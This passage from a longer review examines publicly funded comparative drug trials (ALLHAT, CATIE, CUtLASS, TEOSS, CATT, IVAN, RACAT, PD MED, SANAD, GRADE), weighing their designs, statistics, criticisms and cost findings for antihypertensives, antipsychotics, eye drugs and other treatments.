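Du and colleagues also found that patients on ACE inhibitors or a related class of drugs in 2007 had a 26 percent higher risk of death than patients on diuretics. This figure deserves much less weight than the randomised results because by 2007 doctors had chosen the drugs, and they often give ACE inhibitors to people who already have heart or kidney problems.

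### Where the guidelines ended up

ALLHAT immediately influenced official advice. The 2003 US guideline, JNC 7, drew heavily on it and recommended that doctors start most patients with uncomplicated high blood pressure on a thiazide-type diuretic.

Later guidelines dropped that preference. The 2025 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lists four classes as suitable first drugs: thiazide-type diuretics, calcium channel blockers, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers (a newer class that acts on the same hormone as ACE inhibitors). For people with blood pressure at or above 140/90, it recommends starting with two drugs from different classes, ideally in one pill. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline includes the same four classes and advises most patients to start with a combination.

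The choice of first drug matters less when patients start on two. ALLHAT suggested as much, since by the fifth year its patients were taking an average of nearly two blood pressure drugs each, despite the awkward choice of add-ons.

ALLHAT's most durable finding is that the diuretic, an old drug sold at a fraction of the price, prevented heart attacks and deaths as well as the two newer drugs that stayed in the trial. Follow-up over 23 years has not overturned this. The evidence is also solid that the diuretic prevented more heart failure than amlodipine while patients took the drugs as assigned, and its advantage over doxazosin was larger still. The claim that it was superior to lisinopril is much weaker for patients who are not black. ALLHAT's advice to prefer diuretics over every other class went further than its primary outcome could support, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 guideline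 repeats it.

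## Antipsychotic drugs: CATIE, CUtLASS and their critics

By 2005 second-generation antipsychotics held about 90 percent of the US market. Doctors expected them to control symptoms better than the older drugs and to cause fewer movement problems. They also cost roughly ten times as much, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH 2005), which funded CATIE. NEJM Clinician reports that in late-stage company trials the newer drugs had consistently beaten the older ones, especially on "negative" symptoms such as loss of emotion and interest.

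Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia*, the main CATIE paper, that the evidence that newer drugs worked better was "neither consistent nor robust". The one exception was clozapine, which had repeatedly helped patients when other drugs failed but has severe side effects. Even so, the investigators expected the newer drugs to perform better. Lieberman and Stroup (2011) recall in *The NIMH-CATIE Schizophrenia Study* that when they designed the trial, most researchers and clinicians thought the newer drugs "vastly superior", largely because of company studies and marketing.

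### How CATIE compared five drugs

CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness) ran from January 2001 to December 2004 and cost $42.6 million. It enrolled 1,493 people with schizophrenia at 57 US sites, including university clinics, state mental health agencies, veterans' hospitals and private practices. Before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, the investigators dropped all 33 patients from one site because they doubted its data. Another 28 patients never took a dose, which left 1,432 for the main analysis.

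The average patient was 41 and had first taken an antipsychotic about 14 years earlier. The trial admitted people with other illnesses or a drug or alcohol problem. NIMH contrasts it with company trials, which usually lasted four to eight weeks and enrolled a narrow range of patients.

CATIE compared four second-generation drugs (olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone and ziprasidone) with perphenazine, a first-generation drug. Company trials had mostly used haloperidol as the older drug, and haloperidol is so likely to cause stiffness and restlessness that almost any newer drug seems mild by comparison. The CATIE investigators chose perphenazine because it causes fewer of these side effects, and they kept its dose low to limit them.

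The trial was double-blind. All the drugs came in identical capsules, and doctors could prescribe one to four a day. Patients normally take quetiapine and ziprasidone twice a day and the other three drugs once, so the schedule alone could have revealed which drug a patient was taking. To prevent this, the investigators assigned half the patients taking each once-daily drug to a twice-daily schedule.

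Ziprasidone was added in January 2002, because the FDA had not approved it when the trial began. About 40 percent of the patients had enrolled by then, so comparisons with ziprasidone use only the 889 who enrolled afterwards.

### What the main outcome mixes together

The primary outcome was the time until a patient stopped the assigned drug for any reason, up to 18 months. Patients who stopped could stay in the trial and move on to another drug in a later phase. The investigators chose this measure because people with schizophrenia often stop or change their medication, and because the decision reflects what both patient and doctor think of a drug's benefits and side effects. The time of stopping is also easy to record.

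The drawback of counting all patients who stopped treatment is that it combines very different events. Of the 1,061 who stopped, 340 did so because the drug was not working well enough and 213 because of intolerable side effects. The largest group, 428 patients, decided to stop on their own, and 80 had other reasons. The patients' own decisions might have come from disappointment with the drug, an unrecorded side effect, or the illness itself.

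Some critics called the measure too vague to mean much clinically. Lieberman and Stroup reply that the quality of life of patients who stopped fell during the study and was lower than that of patients who completed it. They also cite insurance and hospital records showing that patients in ordinary care stayed on a new antipsychotic for even less time. This is good evidence that stopping matters, but a doctor can't tell from it how much better off a patient is for staying on one drug three months longer than on another.

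The table gives the main results from Lieberman and colleagues. Apart from the months, the figures are percentages of patients.

| Drug | Stopped for any reason | Median months on the drug | Stopped for lack of efficacy | Stopped for side effects | Gained more than 7 percent in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64 | 9.2 | 15 | 19 | 30 |
| Perphenazine | 75 | 5.6 | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Quetiapine | 82 | 4.6 | 28 | 15 | 16 |
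| Risperidone | 74 | 4.8 | 27 | 10 | 14 |
| Ziprasidone | 79 | 3.5 | 24 | 15 | 7 |

No drug in CATIE did well. Half of the patients had stopped taking their first drug by about six months, and three-quarters by 18 months.

Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, but it had the worst effects on weight and metabolism. Those taking it gained an average of two pounds a month, and their cholesterol and other blood fats rose. Nine percent stopped taking it because of weight gain or metabolic changes, compared with 1 to 4 percent on the other drugs.

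Movement problems led 8 percent of patients on perphenazine to stop taking it, compared with 2 to 4 percent on the newer drugs. Yet the rating scales for stiffness, restlessness and involuntary movements showed no significant differences between the five drugs. Both findings can be true, since a patient may find a tremor unbearable even if it scores low on a scale. Doctors had expected a much larger gap between perphenazine and the newer drugs.

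### Olanzapine against perphenazine

Patients in CATIE stopped taking olanzapine more slowly than the older drug perphenazine, with a hazard ratio of 0.78 (95 percent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.96) and a P-value of 0.021. If the drugs were identical, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2 percent of the time, so olanzapine did better by the ordinary 5 percent standard. This result does not fit easily with newspaper reports of CATIE as a defeat for the newer drugs.

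The investigators had set a stricter standard because they were comparing perphenazine with three newer drugs, not counting ziprasidone. They used Hochberg's method, which tests the largest of the three P-values against 0.05, the next against 0.025 and the smallest against 0.017 (0.05 divided by 3). The values were 0.99 for risperidone, 0.21 for quetiapine and 0.021 for olanzapine, so none passed. Widening olanzapine's confidence interval to match the 0.017 threshold gives about 0.60 to 1.01, which just includes 1. ALLHAT's stroke result for lisinopril also narrowly missed its threshold.

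If the trial had compared only olanzapine and perphenazine, the same data would have shown a statistically significant advantage for olanzapine. Calling the result a tie is therefore misleading, even though the investigators were right to apply the rule they had chosen.

Some secondary outcomes favoured olanzapine more clearly. At any given time, patients on olanzapine were about half as likely as those on perphenazine to stop the drug for lack of efficacy (hazard ratio 0.47). They also had longer periods of successful treatment, meaning mild symptoms or a marked improvement, and that difference did pass the stricter threshold (P = 0.013). Hospital admissions for worsening schizophrenia were 0.29 per patient per year on olanzapine and 0.51 on perphenazine. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that olanzapine appeared the most effective drug, but they called its advantage over perphenazine moderate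 and balanced that advantage against the weight gain.

The trial could also have missed real differences between perphenazine and the other three drugs. It had only 76 percent power to detect a 12-percentage-point difference in stopping rates between perphenazine and a newer drug, and 58 percent when that drug was ziprasidone. The investigators had set no non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept in calling one drug no worse than another.

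Lieberman and Stroup concede this point. They say they designed the trial to show superiority because they believed the newer drugs would prove better, and they argue that any advantage the trial missed must be small.

The confidence intervals are consistent with patients stopping perphenazine up to 8 percent faster than quetiapine, 16 percent faster than ziprasidone, 22 percent faster than risperidone and 59 percent faster than olanzapine. The reply is therefore convincing for quetiapine and reasonable for ziprasidone and risperidone, but it fails for olanzapine. NIMH overstated the findings when it told the public that perphenazine was "equally as effective" as the other three newer drugs.

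### Objections to CATIE's design

Tardive dyskinesia is a disorder of involuntary movements, often of the face and tongue, that can follow long treatment with antipsychotics and may be permanent. In CATIE, 231 patients already had it. *CATIE's surprises* says the investigators faced a dilemma because perphenazine was the drug most likely to make these patients worse, but keeping them off it might influence the trial's outcome. The investigators decided to assign them only to newer drugs.

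The investigators also left patients with tardive dyskinesia out of the newer-drug groups whenever they compared those groups with perphenazine, so the exclusion did not make the comparison unfair. But the result does not show how these patients would do on perphenazine, and they were older, had taken antipsychotics for longer and had more severe symptoms.

The trial was also too short to show how many new cases each drug would cause over a lifetime. Among patients without the disorder at the start, 17 percent of those on perphenazine developed at least mild abnormal movements, compared with 13 to 16 percent on the newer drugs, a difference that chance could easily explain.

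The doses are a more serious problem. *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter to the American Journal of Psychiatry, objected that CATIE gave too little risperidone, quetiapine and ziprasidone. Patients on olanzapine took an average of 20.1 mg a day, when US doctors were prescribing 14 mg. Patients on risperidone took 3.9 mg, close to the usual 3.8 mg. Olanzapine's dose was therefore higher relative to ordinary practice, which may have helped it beat risperidone. The same explanation does not work for quetiapine, which had the highest stopping rate even though its average dose was 40 percent above normal practice.

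Lieberman and colleagues acknowledged that the dose limits for risperidone, quetiapine and ziprasidone might have been too low. Lieberman and Stroup later answered that nobody had shown these drugs to work clearly better at other doses, and that perphenazine had also been at the low end of its range. Their answer is a fair defence of the comparison with perphenazine, but a weaker one of olanzapine's first place.

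The letter also pointed to the drugs patients were taking before the trial. In the olanzapine group, 51 percent did not have to give up another antipsychotic, because they were taking none or were already on olanzapine. The figure was 45 percent for risperidone, 35 percent for quetiapine and 30 percent for ziprasidone. Changing drugs can unsettle a stable patient, so this gave olanzapine an advantage.

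The letter left out perphenazine, though the same problem must have affected it. Only 28 percent of the perphenazine group were taking no antipsychotic when they enrolled, and few of the rest can have been taking perphenazine already. If switching worsened the newer drugs' results, it probably worsened perphenazine's about as much as ziprasidone's. CATIE researchers later repeated the analysis without the patients who had stayed on their old drug, and the pattern of results remained.

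The makers donated the drugs, and each advised on the dose of its own product, but they had no other role in the design or analysis. Eight of the paper's twelve authors reported research money or fees from drug companies, and all eight named Eli Lilly, the maker of olanzapine. A ninth worked for Quintiles, a contract research company that helped run the trial.

These ties are a reason to look closely at the olanzapine result, particularly the olanzapine dose. But they can't explain why a cheap older drug did about as well as risperidone, quetiapine and ziprasidone. That result was bad for the companies selling those three drugs, and the investigators had not predicted it.

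CATIE also excluded people who had had only one episode of schizophrenia and people whose severe symptoms had persisted despite adequate treatment. Its results are much more useful for choosing the next drug for someone with a long history of illness than for choosing a first one, because people in a first episode often respond better to treatment and are more sensitive to side effects.

### Clozapine, later switches and costs

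Patients who stopped their first drug could enter further randomised comparisons. For those whose symptoms had not improved enough, clozapine was the most effective. But that comparison included only 50 patients on the three alternatives, and patients and doctors knew who was taking clozapine. A British trial, CUtLASS 2, supports the finding. *Antipsychotics equivalent?* (2007) reports that the trial randomly assigned either clozapine or another newer drug to 136 patients who had responded poorly to at least two drugs. Clozapine reduced symptoms significantly more over a year, though its advantage in quality of life could have been due to chance.

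The ranking of the other drugs changed from phase to phase. In one comparison, 114 patients who had stopped taking perphenazine received olanzapine, quetiapine or risperidone. The median time on the drug was 9.9 months for quetiapine, 7.1 for olanzapine and 3.6 for risperidone, even though quetiapine had done worst in the first phase. Quetiapine is the least like perphenazine of the three, which may make it more suitable for people who could not tolerate perphenazine. With so few patients, the result may also be partly due to chance.

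Rosenheck and colleagues (2006), in *Cost-effectiveness of second-generation antipsychotics and perphenazine in a randomized trial*, compared the total cost of care by the drug each patient started on. According to a later review of that work, *Second-generation antipsychotics* (2007), starting on perphenazine saved $300 to $600 a month compared with each of the newer drugs. Perphenazine was no less effective on several measures. The cost difference remained when Rosenheck and colleagues assumed the largest available discounts on the newer drugs, and when they counted only the time patients spent on their first drug.

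They warned that many patients had dropped out and that long-term side effects needed more study. Most patients who started on perphenazine also stopped taking it, usually switching to a newer drug. The analysis therefore supports trying perphenazine first more than keeping everyone on it. The savings are also out of date because they depended on the price gap in the early 2000s. Lieberman and Stroup noted in 2011 that risperidone had already become generic.

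### CUtLASS 1 and quality of life

A British trial, CUtLASS 1, had meanwhile examined a similar question with funding from the National Health Service (NHS) and none from companies. It was part of the Cost Utility of the Latest Antipsychotic Drugs in Schizophrenia Study. *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effect on Quality of Life* (Jones, Barnes and colleagues, 2006) reports that the trial enrolled 227 patients from 14 community psychiatric services in England. Their psychiatrists wanted to change their medication because it was working poorly or causing side effects.

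The trial compared older drugs with newer ones as classes. Each psychiatrist first chose the older drug and the newer drug that would best suit the patient, and a remote telephone service then randomly assigned the patient to one class. Patients and psychiatrists knew which drug the patient was taking, but the people who interviewed patients and rated the results did not.

The primary outcome was a score on the Quality of Life Scale, which covers relationships, work, motivation and everyday activities. Jones and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of 5 points would matter clinically, and they predicted that patients on the newer drugs would score higher by that much.

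Both groups began at about 43 points. After a year the older-drug group averaged 53.2 and the newer-drug group 51.3. Over the three follow-up interviews, the older-drug group scored 1.7 points higher, with a confidence interval running from 4.5 points in favour of the older drugs to 1.1 points in favour of the newer ones. This interval rules out the predicted 5-point advantage for the newer drugs. In this respect CUtLASS 1 is stronger evidence than CATIE, which did not find an advantage for most of the newer drugs but also did not specify how large an advantage it was meant to rule out.

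The trial recruited only about 40 percent of the patients it had planned. Jones and colleagues later calculated that a smaller sample was enough, because patients' scores were more stable over the year than they had assumed. A calculation made after the data are in deserves some suspicion, but the confidence interval already reflects the small sample and still excludes 5 points.

The critics' stronger objection was to the choice of drugs. Psychiatrists picked sulpiride for 58 of the 118 patients in the older-drug group, and only eight patients started on haloperidol tablets, the usual comparison in company trials. Sulpiride is sold in Britain but not in the United States, and some doctors believe it causes fewer movement problems than other older drugs. CUtLASS 1 might therefore have tested sulpiride more than older drugs as a class.

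Jones and colleagues answered that a systematic review had not found sulpiride especially effective or especially well tolerated. Sulpiride would also have had to be remarkably good to hide a real advantage for the newer class, since half the older-drug group took something else. This argument is persuasive about the average result, but American doctors still had reason to hesitate, because they could not prescribe sulpiride, the drug that contributed most to that result.

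Switching is a bigger weakness. *Antipsychotics equivalent?* points out that by the end of the year, 51 of the 118 patients assigned to older drugs were taking newer ones. About a third of the newer-drug group had switched to older drugs. As in ALLHAT, switching could have hidden a real difference between the drugs. Jones and colleagues excluded patients who had switched in the first 12 weeks and found a similar result at 12 weeks, with the older drugs 3 points ahead. However, most switching happened later, and excluding patients who switched can create new biases.

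The safest reading is that starting on an older drug did patients no detectable harm over a year, provided they could switch if it didn't suit them. The trial's technical report uses similar wording. This reading is also useful to psychiatrists, who decide which drug to start and can nearly always change it later.

The investigators acknowledged that the NHS had an interest in cheaper drugs, but said they had leaned towards expecting the newer drugs to do better and were surprised by the result. Antipsychotics made up only 2.1 percent of the cost of care in the older-drug group and 3.8 percent in the newer-drug group, while hospital stays made up most of the rest. A newer drug that kept patients out of hospital could easily have offset its higher price, but total costs in the two groups were similar.

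### Young people and long-acting injections

Doctors were also giving the newer drugs to most children and teenagers with schizophrenia. TEOSS, a trial funded by NIMH, tested whether this made sense. In *Double-Blind Comparison of First- and Second-Generation Antipsychotics in Early-Onset Schizophrenia*, Sikich, Frazier and colleagues (2008) report randomly assigning 119 patients aged 8 to 19 to eight weeks of olanzapine, risperidone or an older drug, molindone. Eli Lilly and Janssen donated their drugs but had no part in the design or analysis.

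The investigators had expected response rates of 75 percent on olanzapine, 60 percent on risperidone and 45 percent on molindone. The actual rates were 34, 46 and 50 percent, which reversed the expected order. Patients counted as responders only if they were much improved overall, had at least a 20 percent fall in symptom score and stayed on the drug for the full eight weeks.

Patients on olanzapine gained an average of 6.1 kg in those eight weeks, and those on risperidone gained about 60 percent as much. The weight of patients on molindone hardly changed. In spring 2006 the trial's monitoring board stopped assigning new patients to olanzapine because it was causing more weight gain than the other drugs and showed no sign of working better.

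TEOSS is weak evidence that the three drugs work equally well. It fell well short of its target of 168 patients and ended with about 40 in each group, so even the 16-point gap between molindone and olanzapine could be due to chance. Every patient on molindone also took benztropine, a medicine that prevents some movement problems, which may have hidden a disadvantage of the older drug. Even with benztropine, they reported more akathisia, a distressing restlessness. The evidence on weight is much firmer, because the differences were large and appeared within weeks.

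Another NIMH-funded trial compared two long-acting monthly injections, which doctors often use when patients struggle to take tablets regularly. This avoided the mismatch in CUtLASS 1, where only the older class was available as an injection. Psychiatric News (2014) reports that the investigators randomly assigned 311 adults with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness, to haloperidol decanoate or paliperidone palmitate. Paliperidone, which the body also makes from risperidone, is the newer drug. Treatment lasted up to two years, and the main outcome was whether the drug failed to control the illness, as shown by events such as a psychiatric hospital admission.

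That happened to about a third of the patients in each group. The hazard ratio for paliperidone was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.47, so either drug could be considerably better than the other. As in CATIE, the side effects differed more clearly than the benefits. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports more weight gain on paliperidone and more restlessness on haloperidol.

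An injection of paliperidone cost about $1,000 and one of haloperidol about $35, according to MDedge. At those prices, a year of monthly injections cost about $12,000 for paliperidone and $420 for haloperidol, but the trial did not detect a difference between the drugs on its main outcome. In an editorial quoted by Medical News Today, the psychiatrist Donald Goff advised doctors to choose between them by their likely side effects rather than by efficacy. Goff had received money from Janssen, which makes paliperidone.

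### What pooled trials show

Pooled analyses have since made the division of antipsychotics into two generations look less useful. In 2009 Leucht and colleagues combined trials of newer drugs against older ones, mostly haloperidol. Olanzapine, risperidone, clozapine and amisulpride reduced symptoms more than the older drugs, but five other newer drugs, including quetiapine and ziprasidone, did not. The newer drugs caused fewer movement problems than haloperidol, but most caused more weight gain. Leucht and colleagues suggested that doctors might give up the two categories.

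In 2023 Leucht's group published a pooled analysis of 45 trials that followed a total of more than 11,000 participants for at least six months. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than haloperidol by 0.27 standard deviations, about half the average gap between a newer antipsychotic and placebo. It also beat several newer drugs, including quetiapine and ziprasidone, but its advantage over risperidone was smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations. Patients on olanzapine gained 2.3 to 4.6 kg more than patients on the other drugs.

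These results fit CATIE's first phase well. Olanzapine is modestly better at controlling symptoms but causes more weight gain. A drug's generation is a poor guide to how well it works, since newer drugs can differ from one another as much as they differ from haloperidol.

The 2023 analysis found only a small or uncertain difference between olanzapine and perphenazine. Few long trials other than CATIE have compared perphenazine with the newer drugs, so the analysis hardly confirms CATIE independently. Evidence that the newer drugs as a class are not clearly more effective now comes from many trials, but the case for perphenazine still depends heavily on the 257 patients who took it in CATIE.

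## Public comparisons in other diseases, including those the newer drug won

ALLHAT and CATIE are famous partly because their results surprised doctors. Public trials that confirm expectations get less attention, so the best-known cases may not be typical. Results have been more mixed in eye disease, arthritis, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and diabetes.

### Two eye drugs from one company

In the wet form of age-related macular degeneration, abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina and leak, which damages central vision. Genentech makes two drugs that block VEGF, the protein that drives this growth. It developed bevacizumab (Avastin) for cancer and ranibizumab (Lucentis) for the eye. While ophthalmologists waited for the FDA to approve ranibizumab, they began injecting small amounts of bevacizumab into patients' eyes. This use was off-label, meaning the FDA had not approved it.

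A dose of ranibizumab cost about $2,000 and a dose of bevacizumab about $50. Genentech had little reason to compare them, because a tie would show that its $50 drug could replace its $2,000 one. The US National Eye Institute paid for the comparison, in a trial called CATT. By then American doctors were using bevacizumab more than any other drug for the disease. Unlike ALLHAT and CATIE, which tested expensive drugs, CATT tested a cheap one that doctors had adopted without large trials.

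From February 2008 to December 2009, 44 US centres enrolled 1,208 patients aged 50 or over. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to one of the two drugs and to one of two schedules, with injections either every four weeks or only when a four-weekly check found signs of active disease. They later dropped one centre's 23 patients because of serious protocol breaches.

The primary outcome was the average change, after a year, in the number of letters a patient could read on an eye chart. The non-inferiority margin was 5 letters, or one line of the chart. *Anti-vascular endothelial growth factor for neovascular age-related macular degeneration*, a pooled analysis of earlier trials, found that patients on ranibizumab could read about 18 letters more after a year than patients in control groups. A drug that fell 5 letters short of ranibizumab would keep about 72 percent of that benefit.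 The two antipsychotic trials that Heres and colleagues criticised required a drug to keep little more than 60 percent. The investigators used 99.2 percent confidence intervals to allow for six pairwise comparisons.

The table combines the one-year results with the two-year results in *Ranibizumab and Bevacizumab for Treatment of Neovascular Age-related Macular Degeneration* (Martin, Maguire and colleagues, 2012). The two-year figures cover only patients who kept the same schedule throughout.

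| Group | Letters gained, one year | Letters gained, two years | No fluid in or under the retina at two years (%) | Drug cost per patient over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranibizumab monthly | 8.5 | 8.8 | 45.5 | $44,800 |
| Bevacizumab monthly | 8.0 | 7.8 | 30.2 | $1,170 |
| Ranibizumab as needed | 6.8 | 6.7 | 22.3 | $25,200 |
| Bevacizumab as needed | 5.9 | 5.0 | 13.9 | $705 |

At one year the drugs were equivalent when patients received them on the same schedule. For monthly injections, the confidence interval ran from about 3.9 letters worse on bevacizumab to 2.9 letters better, which is within the equivalence margin. But the comparison between as-needed bevacizumab and monthly ranibizumab was inconclusive. The gap was 2.6 letters and could have been as large as 6. This comparison matters because doctors usually gave bevacizumab as needed, while the trials that established ranibizumab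 had used monthly injections.

After two years, patients on bevacizumab had gained 1.4 fewer letters than patients on ranibizumab (95 percent confidence interval from 3.7 fewer to 0.8 more). The schedule made a slightly larger difference, with patients treated as needed gaining 2.4 fewer letters than those treated on a fixed schedule. Ranibizumab also dried the retina more often. Patients taking bevacizumab as needed had an average of 1.5 more injections over the two years than those taking ranibizumab as needed. The extra doses added little cost at $50 each, but each required another injection into the eye.

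The examiners who tested patients' sight did not know which drug each patient had received. Nobody told the patients either, but insurers' paperwork mentioned ranibizumab and not bevacizumab, because the trial supplied bevacizumab. In exit interviews, 48 percent of ranibizumab patients and 25 percent of bevacizumab patients correctly named their drug. If knowing the drug affected patients' eye chart results, it probably helped ranibizumab, the expensive drug, so it is unlikely to explain the tie.

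*Anti-VEGF therapy*, a 2025 review, reports that by year five CATT's patients had lost the vision they gained in the first two years, although at least half of the eyes still had 20/40 vision or better.

### The same result with a stricter margin

Britain's National Institute for Health Research funded a similar trial, IVAN, at 23 hospitals. *Alternative treatments to inhibit VEGF in age-related choroidal neovascularisation* (Chakravarthy, Harding and colleagues, 2013) reports results for 610 patients, using a non-inferiority margin of 3.5 letters on an eye chart. After two years, patients on bevacizumab read on average 1.37 fewer letters than those on ranibizumab, with a confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 1.01 more. The investigators therefore called bevacizumab "neither non-inferior nor inferior".

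IVAN's estimate is almost identical to CATT's, although the two findings sound different. IVAN's result would have passed with CATT's 5-letter margin, and CATT's two-year result would have narrowly failed with IVAN's stricter one. When the two trials are pooled, bevacizumab is 1.15 letters worse, with an interval from 2.82 worse to 0.51 better, according to the NHS's summary, also titled *Alternative treatments to inhibit VEGF in age related choroidal neovascularisation*. That result passes with either margin. Bevacizumab may be slightly worse, but by less than a line on the eye chart.

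Few health systems would pay the difference in price between ranibizumab and bevacizumab. The NHS's *A randomised controlled trial to assess the clinical effectiveness and cost effectiveness* reports IVAN's estimate that using ranibizumab instead would cost £3.5 million for each extra year of life in full health. The NHS usually pays £20,000 to £30,000 for such a year.

### Whether bevacizumab causes more harm

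The main dispute was over safety. Over two years in CATT, 39.9 percent of bevacizumab patients and 31.7 percent of ranibizumab patients had at least one serious medical event outside the eye, usually a hospital admission. That is one extra patient for every 12 treated with bevacizumab, and the adjusted relative risk was 1.30 (confidence interval 1.07 to 1.57). Rates of death, heart attack and stroke did not differ significantly between the two drugs.

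Martin and colleagues were unsure whether bevacizumab had caused the extra serious events in CATT. At the doses used for cancer, about 500 times as large, it can cause blood clots, bleeding and high blood pressure, but most of the extra events were of other kinds. Patients who had injections every month also had slightly fewer serious events than those treated as needed, the opposite of what one would expect from a toxic drug. However, serious stomach and bowel problems, already a concern when the drug is used for cancer, affected 4.8 percent of bevacizumab patients and 1.8 percent of ranibizumab patients. The coordinators who asked about side effects knew which drug each patient was taking, though the medical monitor who reviewed the serious events did not.

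IVAN did not settle whether bevacizumab is less safe than ranibizumab. Its main safety outcome, which combined arterial clots and admissions for heart failure, occurred in 6 percent of ranibizumab patients and 4 percent of bevacizumab patients, a difference that chance could explain. *Bevacizumab and ranibizumab for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* pooled five trials and found 34 percent higher odds of a serious event on bevacizumab. A Cochrane review by Moja and colleagues (2014) pooled nine trials without company funding and found a relative risk of serious events of 1.08, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.31. CATT's 30 percent excess is therefore probably too high, but a smaller excess remains possible.

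### Why bevacizumab for the eye still lacks US approval

Genentech never asked the FDA to approve bevacizumab for the eye. Pharmacies divide vials of the cancer drug into small syringes, which adds a risk of contamination that CATT avoided by using a sterile filling plant. Outlook Therapeutics has developed a version for eye injections, which the European Commission approved in May 2024 and the UK regulator approved in July.

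The FDA turned down Outlook's product in August 2023, August 2025 and late December 2025. Outlook had to show that the product itself worked, and in its second large trial the drug missed a 3.5-letter non-inferiority margin against ranibizumab at eight weeks, though it met the margin at twelve. As a result, American ophthalmologists were still using the repackaged cancer drug off-label at the start of 2026. Cheaper copies of ranibizumab, which the FDA began approving in 2021, have narrowed the price gap.

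### Older drugs for arthritis and Parkinson's disease

Many people with rheumatoid arthritis still have swollen, painful joints after taking methotrexate, the standard first drug. Doctors can add two other old drugs, sulfasalazine and hydroxychloroquine, or an expensive injected drug such as etanercept. RACAT, a double-blind trial run mainly by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, compared these choices in 353 patients over 48 weeks. Patients who had not improved by week 24 switched to the other treatment.

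O'Dell, Mikuls and colleagues (2013), in *Therapies for Active Rheumatoid Arthritis after Methotrexate Failure*, found that the old combination was not inferior to etanercept. A standard score of disease activity fell by 2.1 points in the group that started on the combination and 2.3 points in the group that started on etanercept. The confidence interval ruled out a shortfall of more than 0.41 points, which was within the noninferiority margin of 0.6. In each group, 27 percent of patients switched to the other treatment.

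Etanercept had an early advantage. At 24 weeks, 22 percent of patients on it had very low disease activity, against 13 percent on the old drugs, according to MDedge. Edward Keystone, an investigator on the trial, said he would still start with a drug like etanercept in patients with highly active disease and a poor outlook. RACAT is good evidence for trying the old drugs first in most other patients, as long as doctors change treatment promptly when those drugs fail.

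PD MED addressed a similar question about Parkinson's disease. Levodopa, in use since the 1960s, controls symptoms well but can eventually cause involuntary movements, so many doctors preferred to start with a newer type of drug and keep levodopa for later. The publicly funded, unblinded trial randomly assigned 1,620 newly diagnosed British patients to levodopa or one of two newer classes, dopamine agonists and MAO-B inhibitors.

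Patients who started on levodopa rated their mobility 1.8 points better on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.5 to 3.0) than those who started on dopamine agonists or MAO-B inhibitors. *Long-term effectiveness of dopamine agonists and monoamine oxidase B inhibitors* (2014) calls this benefit "very small but persistent". Patients knew what they were taking, so expectations could account for some of it. The groups differed much more clearly in how many patients stopped because of side effects, which was 28 percent on dopamine agonists, 23 percent on MAO-B inhibitors and 2 percent on levodopa. Involuntary movements were more common on levodopa, as doctors had feared, but patients' own ratings still favored it.

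### Trials in which a newer drug did better

SANAD, a British epilepsy trial, found in favour of a newer drug. The NHS paid for most of it, and companies contributed some money. One part compared carbamazepine, the standard drug for seizures that start in one area of the brain, with four newer drugs in 1,721 patients. Its two primary outcomes were how long patients went before the treatment failed and how long they took to achieve a year without seizures.

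Marson and colleagues reported in the Lancet in 2007 that patients went longer before treatment failed on lamotrigine than on carbamazepine (hazard ratio 0.78, confidence interval 0.63 to 0.97). Lamotrigine did not control seizures better; patients on it reached a seizure-free year at 0.91 times the rate of those on carbamazepine, a difference that was not significant (0.77 to 1.09). Its advantage was mainly that patients tolerated it better. The result is less secure than a blinded one would be, because patients and doctors knew which drug was being used and "failure" depended partly on their decision to stop it.

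The other newer drugs did not do as well as lamotrigine. Patients on gabapentin took significantly longer than those on carbamazepine to reach a year without seizures. In the second part of SANAD, which enrolled 716 patients, mostly with generalised epilepsy, the older drug valproate controlled seizures better than lamotrigine. Valproate can seriously harm a fetus, which limits its use in women who may become pregnant. By the time the same group ran SANAD II, lamotrigine had become the standard treatment. That trial did not show that levetiracetam, a newer drug that many doctors had come to prefer, was non-inferior to lamotrigine.

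GRADE, a diabetes trial funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health, is even harder to describe as a win for old or new drugs. It enrolled 5,047 people with type 2 diabetes who were taking metformin and randomly assigned them to add one of four drugs. The primary outcome was a rise in average blood sugar to a set threshold, an HbA1c of 7 percent. Over an average of five years, the yearly rates per 100 patients were:

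- 26.1 on liraglutide, an expensive newer drug
- 26.5 on insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin
- 30.4 on glimepiride, a cheap pill from an old class
- 38.1 on sitagliptin, a newer and more expensive pill

Liraglutide did better than glimepiride, the cheap pill, while sitagliptin did worse. Patients on liraglutide also had about 30 percent less cardiovascular disease than the other three groups combined, though this was a secondary outcome. Glimepiride caused severely low blood sugar in 2.2 percent of patients, the highest rate of the four drugs, compared with 0.7 percent on sitagliptin. A doctor might reasonably choose sitagliptin for someone at high risk of such episodes, even though it came last on the main test. GRADE did not include SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs that became important while the trial was running.

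The clearest win for an expensive drug came from the same field as CATT. In 2015 a research network funded by the National Institutes of Health published a trial of three drugs in 660 patients with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. A dose of aflibercept cost about $1,950, ranibizumab $1,200 and bevacizumab $50. The makers of aflibercept and ranibizumab donated their drugs.

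Among patients with only mildly impaired sight, the three drugs did equally well after a year, with gains of 7.5 to 8.3 letters. Among those who started at 20/50 or worse, patients gained 18.9 letters on aflibercept, 14.2 on ranibizumab and 11.8 on bevacizumab. The investigators had planned to compare these groups. The 7-letter gap between aflibercept and bevacizumab is larger than CATT's non-inferiority margin. After two years the gap had narrowed to about 5 letters but was still significant.

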